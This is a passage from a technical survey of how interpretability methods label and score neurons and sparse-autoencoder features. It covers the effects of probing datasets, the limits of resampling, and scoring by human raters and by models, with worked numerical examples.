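The neuron is the same in every row, but its label is whichever animal is more common. An IoU of 0.83 is far higher than most hidden neurons reach, so a researcher would have no reason to suspect that the label leaves out one of the two animals.

Precision and lift would give a tie in all three datasets, because the neuron is active on every dog and every cat however many there are. Recall has the same problem as IoU, since it depends on the mix of images inside the neuron mask.

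The mix of images can also decide how broad the label is. Suppose the first dataset also contains ten horses and "animal" is added to the list. "Animal" then has an IoU of 120/130, or 0.92, which is higher than the IoU of "dog". With 100 horses, the IoU of "animal" falls to 0.55 and "dog" again scores higher, although the neuron doesn't respond to horses in either case.

### What Broden contains

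Bau and colleagues built Broden, the image collection behind Network Dissection, from five existing datasets. They merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only concepts with at least ten images. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept |
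|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11 | generated automatically | 59,250 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |

(The concepts add up to more than Broden's total of 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.)

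The average colour appears in about 1,600 times as many images as the average scene. A typical scene appears in only 38 images, so a few unusual photographs can noticeably change its score.

Network Dissection scores a concept only on images with labels of the same category, so concepts from different categories are compared using scores from different sets of images. Suppose a neuron is active on 600 pixels of the texture images, 500 of which are labelled "striped", a texture that covers 2,000 pixels in all. The neuron is also active on 6,000 pixels of the object images, including 1,000 of the 3,000 pixels labelled "crosswalk".

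| Label | IoU on its own category's images | IoU on both sets of images |
|---|---|---|
| striped | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| crosswalk | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Under the rule, "striped" scores higher than "crosswalk", and the neuron's activity on the object images has no effect on the score for "striped". Without the rule, all 6,000 active pixels in those images count against "striped", and "crosswalk" scores higher. Which label is better depends on whether the other 5,000 pixels show stripes, and nobody has labelled them for texture.

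If a neuron responds to something that Broden has no label for, it gets a low score or the nearest available label. In the scene-trained AlexNet, people described one neuron as responding to windows, while the best match in Broden was the texture "chequered". The shortage of labels is worst in the first layer. Of the 57 neurons there that people could name, Zhou and colleagues classed 36 as colour neurons and 19 as texture neurons, but Broden has only 58 concepts in those two categories.

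A low score may therefore mean that the neuron has no clear meaning or that the dataset lacks the concept. The dataset's coverage also complicates comparisons between networks. Bau and colleagues found that training on scenes produced more detectors for high-level concepts than training on ImageNet did. Part of that difference could come from Broden, which takes all its scenes and many of its objects from a scene dataset. If a network had separate neurons for ten dog breeds and Broden had no names for the breeds, all ten would count as a single "dog" detector.

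### The same neurons on different datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the probing dataset affects the labels by labelling the same neurons twice. They applied Network Dissection to the second-to-last layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, first with ADE20K (19,733 images) and then with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden. Pascal has many photographs of animals and vehicles.

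Of the 123 neurons that passed the 0.04 cut-off on both datasets, 69 (56%) got very different labels, according to the full list in the appendix. The main text gives the number as 60. The researchers used their judgement to separate "similar" labels from "very different" ones, and they were fairly generous, counting "runway" and "airplane" as similar.

| Neuron | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal |
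|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

Seven neurons had the label "pool table" on ADE20K. On Pascal, their labels were "airplane", "bird", "ceiling", "food", "horse", "motorbike" and "TV monitor".

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in what the images show. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. If each dog filled a tenth of its image, dogs would cover 1.2% of the pixels in Pascal and 0.05% in ADE20K. If a neuron's mask covered 0.5% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU for "dog" would then be 0.42 on Pascal and 0.10 on ADE20K. Pascal's bedroom images also tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole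 room.

Another possible explanation is that the neurons respond to several unrelated things, and each dataset picks out a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 neurons had an IoU above 0.04 for both of their labels, and concluded that this is not the explanation.

This check probably misses many mixed neurons. All 69 had passed 0.04 for both labels, each on its own dataset, so the other 62 must have failed because a label scored badly on the dataset that hadn't produced it. A neuron that responds to both concepts can easily fail this way. In a dataset of 100 dogs and four cats, the pet neuron has an IoU of only 0.038 for "cat", although it is active on every cat. The result of 7 shows that few neurons have two good labels on the same dataset, but it doesn't rule out neurons like the pet neuron.

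The effect also appears without IoU. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each dataset to find the direction in the network's activations that best separates images with the concept from images without it. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, where 1 would mean identical directions.

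### Choosing a dataset like the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the images the network was trained on. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's final layer from scratch on the probing images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The new layer agreed with the old one on 75.7% of images from ADE20K and 63.7% from Pascal. Agreement was 89.3% for a network trained on bird photographs and probed with test images from the same collection. A low figure suggests that the probing images lack some of what the final layer uses, regardless of which vocabulary is chosen.

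*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (November 2025) gives an extreme example of a mismatch. La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K to label the neurons of a network trained to recognise bird species. For the strongest activations, the best-matching concepts included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, both far above the 0.04 cut-off.

They call these concepts hallucinations of the network. The labels may be accurate for ADE20K, since the neuron's strongest activations there fall on pool tables, but they are of little use to someone who wants to know how the network tells one bird from another.

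Methods of this kind make such labels more likely because they set the threshold from the activations on the probing dataset itself. Suppose that a neuron reaches an activation of 10 on the bird it responds to most strongly but never exceeds 2 on ADE20K. A rule that keeps the top 0.5% will still produce a full-sized mask on ADE20K, made up of activations that would count as weak on birds. A threshold carried over from the training images would leave that mask empty, showing that the dataset contains nothing the neuron responds to strongly.

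La Rosa and Gilpin also labelled 50 neurons of a scene-trained ResNet18 on six other sets of human annotations. The table gives the average IoU of the best formula with up to three concepts, for the strongest and weakest of five activation ranges.

| Annotations | Strongest range | Weakest range |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, extended to 847 concepts | 0.098 | 0.218 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.078 | 0.152 |
| Pascal-Context | 0.077 | 0.177 |
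| Pascal VOC | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 0.053 | 0.304 |
| Cityscapes | 0.050 | 0.294 |

For the same neurons, the average score in the strongest range is almost twice as high on the extended ADE20K as on Cityscapes. A fixed cut-off such as 0.04 is therefore much easier to pass on some datasets than on others. Mapillary Vistas and Cityscapes consist of street scenes, so they probably lack most of the objects that a general scene network has learned. They have by far the highest scores in the weakest range, where labels tend to be uninformative. Roads, buildings and sky fill much of a street photograph, so they overlap with almost any mask.

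Some comparisons across datasets can't isolate the effect of the dataset. Sen Sarma and colleagues report 32 neurons with confirmed concept-induction labels on SUN2012 and 19 on ADE20K, though the original ADE20K study's results imply 20. They used InceptionV3 for SUN2012, but the ADE20K study used ResNet50V2, and each network was trained on its own dataset. The difference could therefore come from the images, the annotations, the training or the architecture. The training classes clearly affected the labels, as six of the 32 confirmed neurons are labelled "snowy mountain", one of the ten classes that the SUN2012 network was trained to recognise.

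### Patterns that exist only in one body of text

Text datasets can mislead in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a large dataset of sentences through BERT, an early language model, chose a neuron in the final layer and read the sentences that activated it most. The sentences appeared to share a clear pattern, but the researchers found that such a pattern can be illusory.

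They trace the illusion to two causes. First, the geometry of BERT's sentence representations means that a direction can match a concept within a single dataset without matching it in general. Second, common text datasets cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. They recommend running such experiments on several datasets.

Suppose a neuron responds to short commands. In a collection of recipes, its top sentences would be things like "Stir well", and a researcher might label it "cooking". In a collection of software manuals, the same neuron might get the label "computers". Testing "cooking" on held-out recipe sentences would not expose the mistake, because those sentences are about cooking too. Held-out data protects against chance matches, but only data from a different source can reveal a pattern that is specific to the dataset. The ImageNet test of unit 150, the airplane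 neuron, was so informative because it used a different source.

### Masks from a model and words from the user

Because human annotation is expensive, many studies rely on Broden or parts of it. La Rosa and Gilpin replace the annotators with an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which takes any list of words and assigns one of them to each pixel. Researchers can then use unlabelled images and choose their own concepts.

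To test the effect of changing only the source of the masks, they labelled all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained ResNet18 on ADE20K, using the dataset's own concept names. The average IoU for the strongest activations was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with the model's masks. For the weakest activations, it was 0.219 with human masks and 0.212 with the model's.

The labels agreed less than the scores did. The two sets of labels shared 86% of their concepts for the weakest activations but only 56% for the strongest, which most methods try to explain. Similar average scores are therefore poor evidence that two sources of masks lead to the same labels.

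Many of the disagreements are minor. One neuron was "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with the model's. La Rosa and Gilpin sorted the mismatched concepts by how often they occurred together in the images that activated the neuron:

- 4% of all concepts could be merged under a broader term in WordNet.
- 8% occurred together in more than 75% of the images.
- 17% occurred together in more than 50%.
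- 19% occurred together less often or not at all.

The first two groups are mostly differences of wording or detail. The last is more serious, because nearly a fifth of the concepts seem to refer to different things. La Rosa and Gilpin found that some of these neurons responded to a visual pattern that neither list of concepts could express. A few mismatches were clear errors by the segmentation model, which often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines.

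The main advantage of the method is that researchers can choose the words freely. One neuron seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, but ADE20K has no such label, and the best formula was about trade names, with an IoU of 0.093. After the missing words were added, the new formula included them and had a higher IoU. For the bird network, the researchers wrote a list of species, colours, shapes and body parts. In a study with 100 participants, the resulting labels averaged 4.30 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 1.51 for the labels from ADE20K.

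La Rosa and Gilpin argue that adding words can't make a label less faithful, because the search will discard any word that doesn't fit. This is true if the other masks stay the same, but a higher score is then almost guaranteed. That higher score is weak evidence for the new label if the researcher chose the extra words by looking at the same images used for scoring. Scoring the label on new images would be a fairer test.

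Adding a word to the list may also change the masks for other concepts. The model must give every pixel exactly one word from the list, so it assigns the pixels of an object with no suitable word to some other concept. If the list contains "building" but not "shop", shop fronts may count as buildings, and adding "shop" then shrinks the mask for "building". If the list contains both "animal" and "cat", the model must label each cat pixel with only one of them, although both are correct.

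Here, a missing word can distort the masks of the words that remain, whereas with human annotations it only removes a candidate. La Rosa and Gilpin reduce the problem by putting broad and narrow terms on separate lists and adding catch-all words such as "background" and "other". When they added words, their own labels changed little, apart from the concepts that formulas excluded with AND NOT. They expect larger changes when the original list is far from complete.

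### A longer list of candidates

The candidate list also affected the scores in Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. Oikarinen and Weng tried two versions. One used the class names from the network's own dataset, plus broader categories for ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The other added Broden's concepts and 6,800 English nouns, and used SigLIP to estimate which of them each image contained.

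| Network | Class names, human labels | Longer list, SigLIP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (scenes) | 0.339 | 0.437 | 0.098 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.292 | 0.377 | 0.085 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | 0.433 | 0.497 | 0.064 |
| ViT-L/32 (ImageNet) | 0.188 | 0.218 | 0.030 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.324 | 0.349 | 0.025 |

The scores are correlations between predicted and actual activations. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the gains came from the longer list, which can describe more kinds of neuron, and from SigLIP, whose concepts are likely to be closer to those of the related model they used for testing. Some class names also put the first version at a disadvantage. For example, the testing model has difficulty recognising "leporid", a broader term for rabbits, from the name alone.

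The list and the source of the annotations changed together, so these results can't show how much each contributed. The scene network had the largest gain, and its short list contained only names of scenes and no objects, which hints that the list matters.

A longer list of words can't make up for missing images. Oikarinen and Weng kept only the words that SigLIP found with reasonable confidence in at least a few probing images. This is sensible, because a concept that never occurs can't be tested, but it also means no label can name something the dataset doesn't show.

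### How many images are enough

Even a well-chosen dataset is only a sample, so scores measured on it have some error. Yan and colleagues bound this error at √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. Only images that count towards the metric add to n, so n can be tiny even when the dataset is large. For inverse AUC, n is N × g × (1 − g), where N is the total number of images and g is the concept's frequency.

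The next table applies the bound to 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set. The neuron is active on 5% of them, the concept occurs in 0.1%, and δ is 5%. The neuron is active on 90% of the images that contain the concept, as in Yan and colleagues' simulation of a rare concept.

| Metric | Images that count | n | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all | 50,000 | 0.006 |
| IoU | in either mask | 2,505 | 0.027 |
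| Recall | neuron active | 2,500 | 0.027 |
| Precision | concept present | 50 | 0.19 |
| Inverse AUC | see formula | 50 | 0.19 |

Yan and colleagues use the opposite names for precision and recall, so their warning that recall is unreliable for rare concepts applies to precision here. Precision depends only on images with the concept, and there are just 50 of them. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would require about 740 such images, or 740,000 images in total if the concept stayed equally rare.

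The number of images that have the concept also limits the accuracy of inverse AUC. The score compares each of the 50 images that have the concept with every image that doesn't, which makes about 2.5 million pairs. But each of the 50 appears in 49,950 of those pairs, so a few unusual images affect tens of thousands of comparisons.

These are worst-case margins. Yan and colleagues also measured the errors for output neurons of a ResNet-50, using each neuron's own class as the concept, and inverse AUC did much better than in their simulations. They suggest this is because these neurons separate their classes from everything else especially well. If nearly every image of a class ranks above nearly every other image, it makes little difference which 50 are sampled. Hidden neurons rarely separate concepts this well.

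The margin for IoU is larger than the true IoU in this example, 0.018. When choosing among many labels, the winner's score may be too high by one margin and the best label's score too low by another, so the bound guarantees only that the winner's true score is within two margins of the best. With 1,000 candidates and 2,505 images counting towards each IoU, two margins come to about 0.09. The average IoU of single-concept labels in Mu and Andreas's study was 0.059, so for a typical hidden neuron the guarantee would hold for almost any label.

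Labels change with the number of images in the probing dataset. Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on the same neurons with between 100 and 50,000 images. One neuron's labels included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another's included "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles". In simulations with 1,000 candidate concepts, the error from choosing the wrong label shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images, so halving the error takes about four times as many images.

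### Resampling the dataset

Instead of reporting a single label, a researcher can report every label that might plausibly have won with a slightly different sample. Yan and colleagues do this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique:

1. Draw images at random from the probing dataset until the new sample is as large as the original. The same image can be drawn more than once.
2. Run the labelling method on the new sample and record the winner.
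3. Repeat 100 times and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add labels to a set until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 wins.

For the pet neuron, a dataset with 65 dogs and 55 cats would give "dog" in about 81% of samples, "cat" in about 17%, and a tie in the rest. The set would contain both labels, which is more informative than "dog" alone.

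The extra computing is modest, because the network processes each image only once. With about 1,200 candidate concepts, 100 rounds of CLIP-Dissect took 65 seconds on top of the 212 seconds needed to collect the activations. With 20,000 candidates, they took 349 seconds on top of 278.

The labels were much more stable in some networks than in others. The table shows how often a neuron's most common label was chosen, averaged over neurons, and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the rounds.

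| Network | Network Dissection: top label | Labels for 90% | CLIP-Dissect: top label | Labels for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

A single label from Network Dissection would be reasonably repeatable for ViT-B/16 and close to arbitrary for ConvNeXt-Base. But stable labels aren't necessarily accurate, since a method that called every neuron "grey" would be perfectly stable. A method that alternated between "sofa" and "couch" would also look unstable without being wrong.

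### What the guarantee assumes

Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the desired concept. Any concept left out of the set won at most 5 of the 100 rounds, and the desired concept is very unlikely to win so few if it has a good chance of winning each round.

The proof has two stated assumptions. The desired concept must be on the list of candidates, and its true score must be higher than every other candidate's by some fixed amount. The pet neuron violates the first, because "pet" isn't on the list. A neuron best described as responding to lamps violates the second if "bedroom" has the higher IoU. In that case, more data and more rounds would only make the method more likely to choose "bedroom".

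The number of images needed also depends on the size of the lead. With a lead of 0.2 in IoU, the proof requires about 530 images in the masks to give the desired concept a 95% chance of winning a round against 1,000 candidates. With a lead of 0.02, which is more realistic for hidden neurons, it requires about 53,000.

The proof also calculates the chance of winning a round as if each round used new images from the population, and it treats the 100 rounds as independent, but all of them reuse one dataset. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common in the population but the dataset happens to have 80 dogs and 40 cats. Nearly every round will then return "dog", and the 100 rounds will repeat the same sampling error instead of providing 100 separate pieces of evidence. The real probability that the set contains the desired concept can therefore be lower than the theorem implies.

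Resampling also can't reveal what the dataset lacks. Each round leaves out about 37% of the images and repeats some of the others, but never adds new ones. If the dataset had no cats, the pet neuron would get the label "dog" in all 100 rounds, so the set would contain only that label, which would look perfectly stable. Resampling can't reveal missing words either, because every round uses the same word list.

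Labels look much more reliable when the probing dataset is resampled than when it is replaced. In ResNet-50, resampling gave Network Dissection a different label from the usual one in about one round in five, and some of those changes may have been between near-synonyms. When Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced ADE20K with Pascal, more than half of the neurons they compared got a very different label, even though all of them had passed the cut-off on both datasets. The tests used different networks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a researcher who relied on resampling alone would probably be overconfident. For the 54 neurons that kept the same or a similar label on both datasets, that agreement is stronger evidence for the label than any number of resamples from one dataset could provide.

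## Scoring when people or models supply the concept labels

Most metrics need to know which inputs in the probing dataset contain the concept. Ready-made annotations cover only a fixed list of words, so for a free-form label someone has to check the inputs one by one. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that this costs about $600 for one label on 50,000 images, and close to $1 million for a few thousand neurons. The raters are workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Three people rate every image, and each task covers 15 images and costs $0.06.

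Evaluators therefore label only some inputs, have a model do the labelling, or generate new inputs that match the neuron's label. Each shortcut affects which errors the score can detect.

### Showing raters only the strongest activations

In the cheapest kind of study, raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label fits. With 15 images and three raters, this costs $0.18 per label on Mechanical Turk. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this procedure measures only recall, so it accepts labels that are too broad.

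Some studies score how well a label fits the top images as a group instead of checking it against each one. Oikarinen and colleagues regard this as a less precise version of the same test.

Besides being too broad for a neuron's strongest activations, a label that passes can leave out most of what the neuron does. For example, "skiing" would pass as a label for the ResNet-50 neuron that activates strongly for skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2025) argues more generally that looking only at extreme activations misses information that a network encodes at other levels.

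### Choosing which images people label

Labelling a random sample of the dataset would avoid both problems, but most concepts are too rare for a small sample. If 50 of 50,000 images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them, in which case the correlation can't be calculated.

*Beyond Top Activations* instead picks images according to how much they are likely to affect the correlation. Pearson correlation is an average, over all images, of the product ā × c̄. Here ā is the neuron's activation and c̄ is the concept's presence, each with its mean subtracted and then divided by its standard deviation. The most efficient sample draws each image with a probability proportional to the size of that product. The activations are known, but the concept's presence is what the raters are supposed to determine, so SigLIP, the image-text model used in Linear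 Explanations, provides a rough guess. The sampling probability is

q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x),

where q_SigLIP is the probability based on SigLIP's guesses and p is the equal probability that every image would have in a random sample. The second term gives images that SigLIP overlooked some chance of selection.

This sample contains far too many images of the concept, so each image is weighted by p/q. Suppose SigLIP flags 100 of the 50,000 images, including all 50 that contain the concept, and q_SigLIP is the same for each flagged image. A sample of 180 would then have about 144 flagged images and 36 others. About half of the flagged images, or 72, would contain the concept. Without weights, the estimated frequency of the concept would be 72/180, or 40%. Each flagged image has a weight of 0.0025, so the weighted estimate is 72 × 0.0025 / 180, or 0.1%, which is the true frequency.

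Guided sampling needs about one-thirteenth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. When SigLIP's AUC was above 0.99, guided sampling cut the average error of a 180-image estimate from 68% of the true correlation to 9%. When the AUC was below 0.6, the error stayed at about 27%. The method therefore helps least with concepts that SigLIP can't recognise, where human judgement matters most.

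### Combining ratings that disagree

Mechanical Turk workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time in a test against ImageNet's own labels. Because of the weights, some of these errors have a large effect. In the example, each of the 36 unflagged images has a weight of 5. If raters wrongly mark one of them, the estimated frequency of the concept rises from 0.1% to 2.9%. A majority vote among three raters would still be wrong 13% of the time, or on about five of the 36.

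*Beyond Top Activations* replaces the vote with Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. The prior can be 5% for every image or SigLIP's estimate for each image. The table gives the resulting probability that the concept is present for three raters, each with a 23% error rate.

| Raters who marked the concept | Majority vote | Prior 5% | Prior 90% | Prior 0.1% |
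|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.19 | < 0.001 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.73 | < 0.001 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.036 |

With a 5% prior, two votes out of three are weak evidence, because mistaken votes on the many images without the concept outnumber correct votes on the few that have it. A prior from SigLIP removes most of these mistakes, but it can also outweigh the raters' votes. If SigLIP's prior is 0.1%, even three unanimous votes raise the probability to only 3.6%. The resulting score combines human and model judgement, and depends mostly on the model for images on which SigLIP is confident.

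In a simulation with 23% rater error, random sampling with majority votes needed about 40 times as many ratings as guided sampling with Bayes' rule to reach the same accuracy. For 1,000 labels, using guided sampling with Bayes' rule reduces the cost from about $90,000 to $2,160, or $2.16 per label. The two techniques also worked best together in a test on Mechanical Turk with ten neurons and nine raters per image. Even so, at $2.16 per label, the expected error is about 20% of the true correlation with SigLIP's prior and 25% with the fixed prior.

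### Which labelling methods did best

The full study covered 100 random neurons from each of two ImageNet networks. For every label, three people rated each of 180 images. An earlier automated comparison, which used SigLIP instead of human raters, had narrowed the candidates to five methods. It eliminated Network Dissection and MILAN, which had correlations of only 0.034 and 0.019 on the vision transformer.

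Two of the five remaining methods, Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) and MAIA, use large language models. DnD writes a description based on a neuron's top images. MAIA is an agent that can also generate and edit images to test hypotheses about a neuron. The table gives the average correlation of each method's labels under the two priors. INVERT and Linear Explanations were limited to one concept per label.

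| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, fixed prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to the fact that it is the only one of the five methods that fits the full range of activations. The language-model methods did no better than the simpler ones, partly because they focus on top-activating images, which makes their labels too specific, and partly because their descriptions vary more in quality.

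The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain. Linear Explanations uses a SigLIP model to choose its labels, so a prior from a related SigLIP model may favour it. With the fixed prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43), though its leads over the other three methods were significant in both. The human ratings alone support the conclusion that Linear Explanations is at least as good as CLIP-Dissect, but not that it is much better.

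The choice of prior also changes the scores. In the vision transformer, the same labels from Linear Explanations have an average correlation of 0.102 or 0.245, depending on how the study combines the ratings. Correlations from two human studies are therefore comparable only if both studies handled rater error the same way.

Using SigLIP's judgements without human raters gave an error only about 15% higher than the human study's. On a small budget, a researcher may get better results from the model than from a few noisy ratings. However, the validation used fairly unambiguous ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognises well. A label such as "the area where you can sit and reach a table" would be a much harder test.

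### Asking a language model to predict activations

For language models, another model usually does the rating. In the method OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons, GPT-4 reads a label and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. According to Huang and colleagues, the method uses ten text excerpts to compute the score, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random.

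This mixture reduces the work of testing, but it hides false positives. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001", but the score can reflect this only if "2001" appears in the sample. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that it appears in any of the five random excerpts, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score.

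Oikarinen and colleagues tested a larger mixture of 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random inputs. They used the extra-labels test, which adds marks to a label at random until it has twice as many. Ordinary correlation fell for 99.9% of real neurons, but correlation on the mixed sample fell for only 60.3%.

To see why, suppose a neuron is active on 200 of 100,000 inputs. The table compares labels that cover all 200 but also apply to other inputs. The last two columns describe a sample of 25 top and 25 random inputs, assuming none of the random ones activates the neuron.

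| Inputs the label covers | Correlation on all inputs | Chance that the sample contains no false positive | Most likely correlation on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (correct) | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 400 | 0.71 | 95% | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 64% | 1 |
| 20,000 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.82 |

A label that is ten times too broad will usually get a perfect score, and one that is a hundred times too broad will typically get 0.82. Half the inputs in the sample activate the neuron, compared with 0.2% of the dataset, so the few false positives among the random inputs have very little effect on the score. The score behaves much like recall. In the experiment with known labels, correlation on the mixed sample averaged 0.661, close to recall's 0.672 and well below the 0.877 for correlation on ordinary samples.

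Oikarinen and colleagues point out that evaluators can safely oversample strong activations if they weight the results to correct for it. The weights remove the bias but can't make up for false positives that the sample missed. For the label that covers 2,000 inputs, 64% of samples would still contain no false positive and give a perfect score. In the others, each random input would stand for 4,000 inputs, so a single false positive would cut the estimate to about 0.21, below the true 0.31. A better sample would also include more inputs that fit the label but may not activate the neuron. Guided sampling adds such inputs when SigLIP recognises the concept.

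### Writing sentences to test a label

Huang and colleagues looked for false positives directly. For each of 300 highly scored GPT-2 labels, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence containing each one. More than 95% of the sentences were valid in a manual check, and the researchers removed the mistakes and ambiguous cases. They used the sentences to measure precision, since the neuron should have been active on all of them. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each passage fit the label.

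The labels had an average F1 of 0.56, which reflects errors that OpenAI's score did not detect. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the original labels did contain some information about their neurons.

Among the 300 labels, the correlation between F1 and OpenAI's score was −0.1. A label with a score of 0.95 was no more likely to do well on the new sentences than one with 0.8. But all 300 labels scored above 0.8, and any relationship looks weaker within such a narrow range, so the score could still be useful over its full range.

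Two choices also make the F1 hard to compare with a score on ordinary text. First, a list of 20 phrases gives common and rare ones equal weight. If a neuron activates on "2000" but not "2001", and "2000" appears three times as often in real text, the label "the years 2000 and 2001" has a precision of 0.75 there but 0.50 on a test that uses each year equally often. Second, Huang and colleagues count every activation above zero, so recall falls when a label leaves out something that activates the neuron only weakly. Correlation gives much less weight to weak activations.

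### Scores for sparse autoencoder features

Model-based scoring remains the usual approach for sparse autoencoder features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, write that most evaluations start with a one-sentence explanation of each feature and measure how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activations on new text. They report little agreement on which benchmarks to use. They also object that a low score may mean either that the feature has no clear meaning or that the explanation was badly written.

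EleutherAI, a research group, uses two tasks that are simpler than predicting an activation for every token. In "detection", a model reads an explanation and picks out the excerpts that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", each excerpt has certain tokens highlighted, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Smaller and faster models can do both tasks, so evaluators can test more text.

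For detection, EleutherAI draws five activating excerpts from across the deciles of a feature's activations, along with 20 random excerpts that don't activate it. This is a clear improvement on using only the top excerpts, because an explanation that fits only the strongest activations now gets a lower score. But the random excerpts are as weak a test for false positives as before. Suppose a feature is active in 0.1% of excerpts, and its explanation fits all of those and 0.9% of the rest. In ordinary text, about nine in ten of the excerpts that fit the explanation would not activate the feature. Yet there is an 83% chance that none of the 20 random excerpts fits the explanation, and then a model that applied it correctly would get a perfect score.

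*Automating interpretability with agents* uses explanations from Delphi, a pipeline that includes fuzzing, as a baseline, and describes Delphi as widely trusted and used in industry. The post counts an explanation as correct only if it accounts for most of the feature's activations and survives "break testing", a deliberate search for cases where the explanation fails. This is a higher standard than detection or fuzzing can test.

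### Generating images from the label

An evaluator can create examples of a concept instead of searching for them. *CoSy* gives a neuron's label to a text-to-image model, which generates a set of pictures. It then compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs, used as controls. One score is the (inverse) AUC for telling generated pictures from controls. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation on the controls. The method needs no annotations and works for any label that the image model can draw.

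These results depend on neurons responding similarly to generated pictures and photographs. The researchers compared the two kinds of image for 50 ImageNet classes in each of four networks, using the output neuron for each class. Generated pictures produced slightly higher activations, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. In a second check, the correct labels for output neurons had an average AUC of 0.98 in ResNet18 and 0.99 in DenseNet161, while random labels averaged 0.47 and 0.44.

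These checks show that *CoSy* can distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, but not from one that is too narrow. There is reason to expect that it can't, because it treats all the control pictures as lacking the concept when some of them contain it. Oikarinen and colleagues compare this with their missing-labels test, which removes a random half of a concept's marks.

Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 control photographs show animals. Of these, 1,000 show dogs, including 100 that show poodles. A neuron is equally active on every picture of a dog and inactive on all others. The image model makes 60 pictures for each label, and a third of its pictures for "animal" show dogs. The table compares the IoU with complete annotations, the IoU when only the generated pictures count as containing the concept, and the AUC, which counts ties as half.

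| Label | IoU, complete annotations | IoU, only generated pictures marked | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.057 | 0.95 |
| poodle | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.95 |
| animal | 0.33 | 0.019 | 0.62 |

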